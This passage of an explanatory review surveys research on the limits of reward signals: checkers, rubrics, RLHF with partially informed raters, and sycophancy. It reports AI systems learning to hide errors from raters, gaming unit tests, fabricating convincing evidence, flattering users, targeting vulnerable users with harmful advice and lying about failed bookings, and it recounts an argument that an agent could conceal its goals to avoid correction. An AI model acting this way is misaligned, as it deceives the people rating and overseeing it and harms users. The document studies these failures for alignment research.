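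Lean could confirm that OpenAI's proof established its stated theorem, but not that this was the theorem mathematicians cared about most. People have to judge that, and they also have to check that the Lean version of a statement means the same as the original. Both jobs are much smaller than checking a long proof, and people can do them before the search begins.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

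Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests.

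They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and accepted any program that passed the original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of hidden tests to find the wrong ones. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for every HumanEval task and 50 for every MBPP task.

Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. More attempts don't solve this problem, because the tests don't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that pass. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, and a strong model gets 85% of tasks right on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made.

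Extra attempts can make the results worse if wrong programs do harm. The researchers counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong program that passed as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no passing program as 0. Even when they treated computing as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the loss was large enough, some weak models did best with no attempts.

This happens because the easy tasks pass first. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and each attempt at one has a 60% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing. On the hard half, the chances are 1% and 2%. If an accepted program scores 1 when correct and −2 when wrong, the average score per task is 0.27 with one attempt and 0.38 with four. After four attempts, nearly all the easy tasks have an accepted program, and most programs that pass after that are wrong answers to hard tasks. The average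 score falls to 0.32 with ten attempts and slightly below zero with a hundred.

Today's models are much stronger than those in the study, and developers can write better tests. But the same weakness affects training, where a model may learn to exploit gaps in the tests, as the agent in the MONA experiment did by listing the expected outputs. Stroebl and colleagues point out that proof checkers are the exception, because they don't accept invalid proofs. If a proof checker fails to confirm a valid proof, the search can try again.

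### Writing the criteria down

For many tasks, there is no automatic test to run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with other software, where several results may be acceptable and their quality depends on context. Developers can extend automatic rewards to such tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer.

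A rubric for a question about a headache might give five points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, three for a correct dose of painkiller and two for plain language. An expert can write the rubric once, and a model can then use it to score thousands of answers. It is also easier to see why an answer scored well from separate marks than from a reward model's single number.

The score still depends on human judgement. Whoever writes the rubric decides what matters, and nothing in the search preserves qualities the rubric leaves out. If the headache rubric doesn't mention drug interactions, an answer with dangerous advice about them can get full marks. Some criteria, such as plain language, also require judging how a reader would react, which the model judge can get wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore describe rubrics and model judges as proxies for what developers want, just as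 learned rewards are. Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same errors.

Some methods need neither a rubric nor an answer key. They reward a model for being confident, or for giving the answer most of its other attempts agree on. These rewards can reinforce a mistake the model makes often. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. They expect people to keep setting objectives and safety limits and running independent audits, even if nobody judges individual answers.

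### Grounded rewards and alignment

Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement captures what a user wants. They suggest a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit each goal. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning from experience.

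Steven Byrnes, who studies how to control the goals of reinforcement learning agents, argues that this does not solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps has no incentive to consider whether the user wants to exercise. If it were powerful enough, it might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise. A network that adjusts the weight given to each signal cannot help if every available combination leads to harm when an agent pursues it hard enough.

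Developers normally deal with such problems by watching what an agent does, correcting the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and then fail suddenly. An agent that plans well enough would foresee that correction would interfere with its goal, and could avoid it by hiding that goal until nobody could stop it. Good behaviour during testing would then be poor evidence of the agent's real goal.

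Like Silver and Sutton, Byrnes expects the most powerful agents to learn mainly from experience. He considers MONA too limiting because he thinks such agents will probably need long-term goals. But he thinks the ability to carry out unexpected long-term plans would also make them dangerous. He believes a suitable reward probably exists, since some people are both highly capable and kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

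His argument rests on reasoning about future agents, not on experiments. It is weaker for a system that only submits proofs to a checker, because the system needs a valid proof to score highly and has few other ways to act. It matters much more for the health assistants and other agents that Silver and Sutton hope to train in the real world. Their safeguard is the user's satisfaction, which an agent could also raise by manipulating the user, as Uesato and colleagues warned.

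## What raters' feedback can and cannot reward

All human feedback, including a user's satisfaction, depends on what the person giving it knows. Raters judge what developers show them, such as an answer, a list of steps or a plan. If two behaviours look the same to raters, they earn the same reward on average, and no amount of training on that reward can teach a system to prefer the better one. This limit applies even to experts who never misjudge what they see.

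### Actual return and believed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what a system does. Their theory concerns the return, which is the total reward for everything that happens during a task, seen or unseen. A rater who reads only a log has to guess what lay behind it. The theory assumes that the rater gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log, and judges the log by the average:

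believed return = sum, over the possible courses of events, of (probability the rater gives it × its actual return)

The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with believed returns as the scores. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same log, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the believed return, up to a constant, and trains the system to maximise it.

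The believed return can be too high or too low. Lang and colleagues call the excess overestimation error and the shortfall underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does,

believed return − actual return = overestimation error − underestimation error

If the policy that RLHF prefers does not have the highest actual return, and the policy that is really best does not have the highest believed return, then RLHF's policy has a higher believed return and a lower actual return than the best one. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for RLHF's policy, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

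A policy shows deceptive inflation if it causes more overestimation than the best policy and looks better as a result. It shows overjustification if it reduces underestimation while lowering the actual return. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave childhood examples of both to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or the child can keep carrying the broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television, so that they notice the work. This is overjustification because it slows the cleaning and annoys the parents. Neither definition requires any intention to mislead, since trial and error is enough to produce misleading behaviour if it earns more reward.

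### Hiding an installation error

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips) normally, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log. The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more.

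Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log ends after the driver, the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent stopped there and a 50% chance that it hid a failure. The return is 1 in the first case and 1 − 6 = −5 in the second, so the rater expects an average return of −2. A failure shown in the log has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, so it looks worse to the rater than a log that ends after the driver. The table gives the average returns for this case and for a harder installation with a more suspicious rater.

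| What the agent does | Actual return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Believed return | Actual return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors looks better to the rater until the rater's suspicion reaches 5/6, at which point a silent log looks as bad as a visible failure.

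The second case shows that a suspicious rater does not always solve the problem. The installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping leaves a silent log, which this rater takes as a sign of a hidden failure. So the agent attempts the installation openly, mainly to show that it has nothing to hide. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers its actual return from 1 to −2.5. Stopping is the right choice whenever the chance of success is below one in three, but no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to choose it. Attempting the installation with errors hidden always looks better to the rater, because it sometimes produces a visible success and otherwise leaves the same log as stopping.

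A trusting rater can also reward the wrong behavior. In another of the paper's examples, installing the software library NumPy successfully produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. A trusting rater assumes that no message means success, so the agent learns to skip the installation. If the rater is suspicious, the agent learns to produce the unwanted log.

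These errors would cancel out if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves. A rater who knew that the agent always hides errors would count every silent log as a failure. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, and raters cannot directly follow the changes.

### What raters do not see of a search

A search involves many steps that raters normally don't see, including the branches it discards. Suppose a user asks whether a drug works, and it does nothing. One system runs a single analysis, which has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. Another runs twenty independent analyses and presents the most favourable result, which gives it a 64% chance of finding a false benefit. If both report a benefit, their answers may be identical, in which case raters have to reward them equally. The second answer could mislead even if every sentence in it were accurate.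 Telling raters how many analyses the search ran would let them discount the result.

Raters also cannot reward an answer that the search never produced. If all 64 drafts of a treatment plan recommend surgery when a cheap drug would be enough, raters can only say which surgical plan is best. An expert might think of the drug but cannot record that idea by choosing between two surgical plans. A high score for the winner is therefore poor evidence that the search was broad enough.

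Overjustification can waste part of a search budget too. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who uses a whole weekly meeting to review the past week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A system could similarly use its budget on checks that look thorough in the final answer instead of exploring more options. Showing raters every branch would avoid some of these problems, but they would have to read far more. Showing the whole search only to the reward model would not help, because it would still learn to predict the verdicts of people who saw just the answer.

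Raters seldom read a whole chain of thought, but their ratings still change it. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought and its answer with the same weights, and a high reward for the answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely. Suppose a model plans a careful answer in half of its chains of thought and a flattering one in the other half, and raters score the careful answers at 0.6 and the flattering ones at 0.8. Training then makes the model more likely to plan to flatter, even though no rater has read either plan.

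Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, habits that the model learns for its answers, such as a cautious tone, can also carry over into its reasoning, even if training gives the reasoning no direct credit. This can make the written reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer. Scoring only the final summary, as DeepSeek did for R1's helpfulness, cannot completely prevent this carryover.

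### What a comparison leaves out

Lang and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes raters correctly. If it does, the share of people who choose one answer over another reveals how much better they think it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) dispute this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and about as many prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate a share.

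Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which answers won can always find the best model, however many comparisons it has. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 units each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable. Training often makes such trade-offs. In one run of direct preference optimisation, the average loss fell, but 27% of the tracked prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

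Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better answer. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and raters took only about 6–10% longer than with plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted raters' valuations of new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, though, so the amounts may not match what people would really pay. The amounts also can't reflect errors that raters don't notice, such as a mistake in medical advice.

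Only the differences between learned rewards are meaningful, so a search can use them to pick the best of 100 candidates but not to determine whether that candidate is good enough to give to the user. Raters also usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the rewards can't be used to compare the best answers to different prompts.

Comparisons also provide little information about calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose two systems each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, but one always states 70% confidence and the other 95%. A rater who does not know the correct answers cannot tell from any single pair which level of confidence is justified. Once the answers are known, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (counting right as 1 and wrong as 0) is 0.21 for the first system and 0.27 for the second, so a reward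 based on results could favour the calibrated one.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Raters may also know things that the learning algorithm has no data on, such as their own income. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users, most of whom are well off. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits most users a little but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

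Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer when a random rater compares them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how this can favour an answer that nobody likes much. Their example has three equally large groups of readers, who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

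| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value. But if readers always choose the summary they value more, the medium one beats the short one in groups A and C and the long one in groups B and C, so it wins two-thirds of its comparisons. If their choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, it wins only 50.3% of them but still ranks first. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so even with this small lead, it would return a medium summary whenever the candidates included one.

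The ranking also depends on which answers raters happen to compare. In another example, Shirali and colleagues raise one answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4%, and the other two answers swap places in the ranking. Developers who collect comparisons from a search could therefore change which answer wins by changing what the search generates. The same paper shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal an answer's average value across groups, even with unlimited data, but that linking two comparisons by the same person allows an approximate correction.

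Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters may have applied different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

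### Which gaps more data would close

When raters split evenly between two answers, each may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. The difference matters because developers might average out random choices, personalise answers for people who firmly disagree, and ask for clarification when neither answer fits.

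Asking raters the same question again separates firm disagreement from random choice, because people with firm preferences repeat their choice, while those choosing at random change it half the time. Letting raters answer "neither" shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two measures together show how much of the split between raters comes from firm disagreement and how much from random choice. They tested the result only on synthetic data built to match their theory.

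More comparisons of the usual kind do reduce random error in the learned reward. The other gaps need different data:

| What the feedback misses | Would more of the same comparisons help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Events that raters cannot see | No | Logs, a record of the search, or information about the outcome |
| Good answers the search never produced | No | Answers from experts or from a different search |
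| How much an improvement matters | Only if the Bradley–Terry model holds and many people judge the same pair | Ratings of importance |
| Whether the best answer is good enough | No | Ratings against a fixed standard |
| Calibration | No | Known outcomes for many answers |
| Firm disagreement between raters | No | Repeated questions to the same raters, or data on who they are |
| Lack of any preference | No | A "neither" option |

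### Asking after the outcome

Raters often have to predict whether an answer will turn out to be useful, and the answer itself can influence the prediction. For example, a shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely promising that a television has the features a customer wants, because the customer finds out only later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore ask for feedback after showing the rater the conversation, the customer's decision and a simulation of what happened next. This simulation does not use the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating a product's features no longer makes the outcome look better.

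The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes. In the shopping task, the customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution. True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

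Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of shopping chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
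| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. However, a language model supplied the training feedback, and people took part only in the test. The outcomes were also simple facts about products, and Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of cause and effect to need more elaborate simulations.

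Even in hindsight, raters can only judge the outcomes they see. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. If raters saw real outcomes instead of simulated ones, an agent might also earn a good rating by tampering with the evidence, which is why MONA does not base approval on results.

### Correcting for what raters believed

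Developers could instead leave what the raters see unchanged and correct the reward for what they believed. Given how likely the raters in the installation example thought a hidden failure was, a program could work backwards from their choices to the value of each outcome. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly, using two settings of the CUDA example and two of the NumPy example. The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none.

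The failure was the CUDA case with 50% success and 50% suspicion, in which the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so raters' choices involving that log depend only on the average value of the two possibilities. If raters think both equally likely, their choices fit a return of 11 for each, but they fit equally well a return of 2 with error messages on and 20 with them off. Under the second pair of values, hiding errors has an average return of 7.5 and showing them has −1. No number of further comparisons could rule out that pair. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted the same ambiguity there.

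Nobody could list a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events in a realistic task, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, raters watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. If developers knew the raters believed this, they could treat the approval as a reward for grasping the ball rather than for what the hand actually did.

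This works only if the feedback can separate the features. If every answer seems to raters either both correct and polite or neither, their ratings reveal only the combined value of correctness and politeness. Ratings of answers that seem correct but rude would separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs about what they see vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

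The model of raters' beliefs does not have to be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this in experiments.

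## Whether raters can tell correct answers from convincing ones

Raters can see a whole answer and still misjudge it. A mistake may take an hour to find when the rater has three minutes, or the answer may say what the rater wants to hear. If raters approve convincing mistakes, RLHF trains the policy to produce more of them, and a search that uses the same reward will select them.

### Three minutes to check an answer

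Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Their first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the team kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key. The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

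The models had 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The team trained them with three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for reading learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- A general reward model for reading learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. It stood in for human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

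To judge the results, the team hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs. A trial round had removed careless and cheating raters from both groups. Readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Pay depended on accuracy. A verdict on a reading question earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong, and a verdict on a program earned between $1 and $9. The raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

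| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Approval of wrong answers, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the model's mistakes became more convincing.

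Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters became less accurate, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people cannot explain the overall drop.

For outcome feedback, this makes approval weaker evidence of quality. Suppose half of a batch of programs work, and raters approve 80% of the working ones. If they also approve 29.6% of the broken ones, 73% of the approved programs work. That share falls to 63% if they approve 47.9% of the broken ones.

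### How the mistakes became convincing

On the reading task, the models made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but what they made up after RLHF was more plausible. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot.

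The trained programming model wrote broken programs that passed every test the raters thought of. In one case, its program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model also split its code into fewer small functions and used more tangled logic, which made the code hard to follow, so raters had to rely on their tests. They found fewer of the obvious mistakes they usually looked for, such as reading past the end of a list.

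When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. So most of the effect seems to have come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward model without the passage

Those flaws were larger than the paper suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The models scored each answer using only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it against the passage.

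The policy also had too little information, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. During training, the code cut each passage to fit a 482-token limit. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of them as insufficient to answer the questions. When they reran the original setup, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

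Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents either. The human judges in the earlier study also didn't have the full passage. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the restrictions.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the full passages.

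The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. These limits probably don't explain the whole result, since most descriptions fitted and a reward for passing two easy tests favours partly correct programs anyway. But the researchers wrote that reward as a rule, so the experiment did not test a reward model trained on human verdicts.

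Chandna and colleagues used no human raters and reran only one of the three setups, so the original human data still stand. Attentive, paid raters who had the full passage approved more wrong answers after the model had trained on a reward that could not detect mistakes. The data do not show that RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the information it needs. Search also depends on the reward model having that information. If a reward model ranks 64 answers about a document it hasn't received, best-of-n will return the most plausible argument.

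### Do raters reward agreement?

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

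To see whether raters encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The effects were modest, at most about six percentage points for any feature.

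The team also tested crowd-workers on 266 misconceptions. The workers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The team had used a reward model to pick the persuasive answer from 4,096 drafts. Workers could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because they were judging someone else's belief, those who chose wrongly were misled by persuasion rather than flattery.

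The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The researchers also used it to choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The answer it chose was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose.

But agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which used a language model as grader to examine three preference datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five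 countries designed to capture diverse values.

The datasets differed most when agreeing was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred less agreement. This shows that human feedback doesn't always favour flattery, but it doesn't establish why the results differed, because the prompts, raters and instructions were all different.

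### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a policy endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the learned reward is 1 for endorsing it and 0 for correcting it. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum endorses the belief 40% of the time, or 8% if the rewards are swapped. Best-of-4 would return an endorsement 59% of the time with the first reward and almost never with the second. The increase in percentage points is smaller when the policy rarely makes the mistake before training. Starting from 1%, the first reward raises endorsement only to 2.7%.

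Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a reward that favours it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the effect of light training depends on the average of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer to the correction. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of ten agreeing answers, each compared with the same correction. For nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, which gives a value of 0.41 each. The tenth is so bad that 99% of raters prefer the correction, which gives a value of −4.60. The average is −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction overall. Strong training can still push the policy towards agreement, because it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

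The researchers then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set where the user suggests something false. The models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A developer who looked only at the overall average could miss both effects.

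Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. This penalty requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and training could exploit the detector's errors too. They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may hold the false belief.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

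According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the causes. An earlier note, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

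The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block future releases, even when user trials look good.

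The episode is good evidence that user approval can hide a fault from a developer. It is weaker evidence against paid raters, because OpenAI says its older reward signals were what restrained the model.

### Training on users' reactions

Other studies find that users reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on personal conflicts in which participants rated sycophantic answers 0.63 points higher for quality than comparable non-sycophantic answers, which scored about 4.9. Participants were also more willing to use the sycophantic AI again, but they became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

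*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at thumbs ratings from real users of Claude. Conversations that seemed likely to undermine users' judgement or control received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Users choose when to leave a rating, so this share may not represent all users' opinions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model on "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They combined a reward model that predicts these reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, a small weight on Love raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, and with too much optimisation the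 model began ending its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users who give feedback can also reveal their weaknesses to the model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on feedback from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, which worked because users could not see the error. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour too.

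In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their descriptions and give them harmful advice, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. Training favours this behaviour because it raises the average approval rate. Suppose good advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of vulnerable ones, while harmful advice earns one from 10% and 90%. Giving everyone good advice earns 79.2% approval, and switching only the vulnerable 2% to harmful advice raises this to 80.2%. Training can optimise for a difference this small, but a developer watching average satisfaction would see nothing alarming.

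Adding ordinary safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

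The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the results show what training can do with such feedback but don't measure how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. The model can still learn tricks that work on most raters.

### Time, expertise and pay

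More time should help raters catch mistakes that careful checking would reveal. At 250 words a minute, a QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as the raters had. People without a time limit produced the answer key, so people can answer the questions when they have enough time. But spending 15 minutes on each comparison in a dataset the size of OpenAI's 65,000 summary comparisons would take about 16,000 hours. Developers could instead give raters that much time on a smaller sample, especially for answers that a search has selected.

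The case for higher pay is weaker, because Wen and colleagues already paid for accuracy and their raters used almost all the time available. A larger bonus can reduce carelessness, but three minutes would still be too short to read a long passage.

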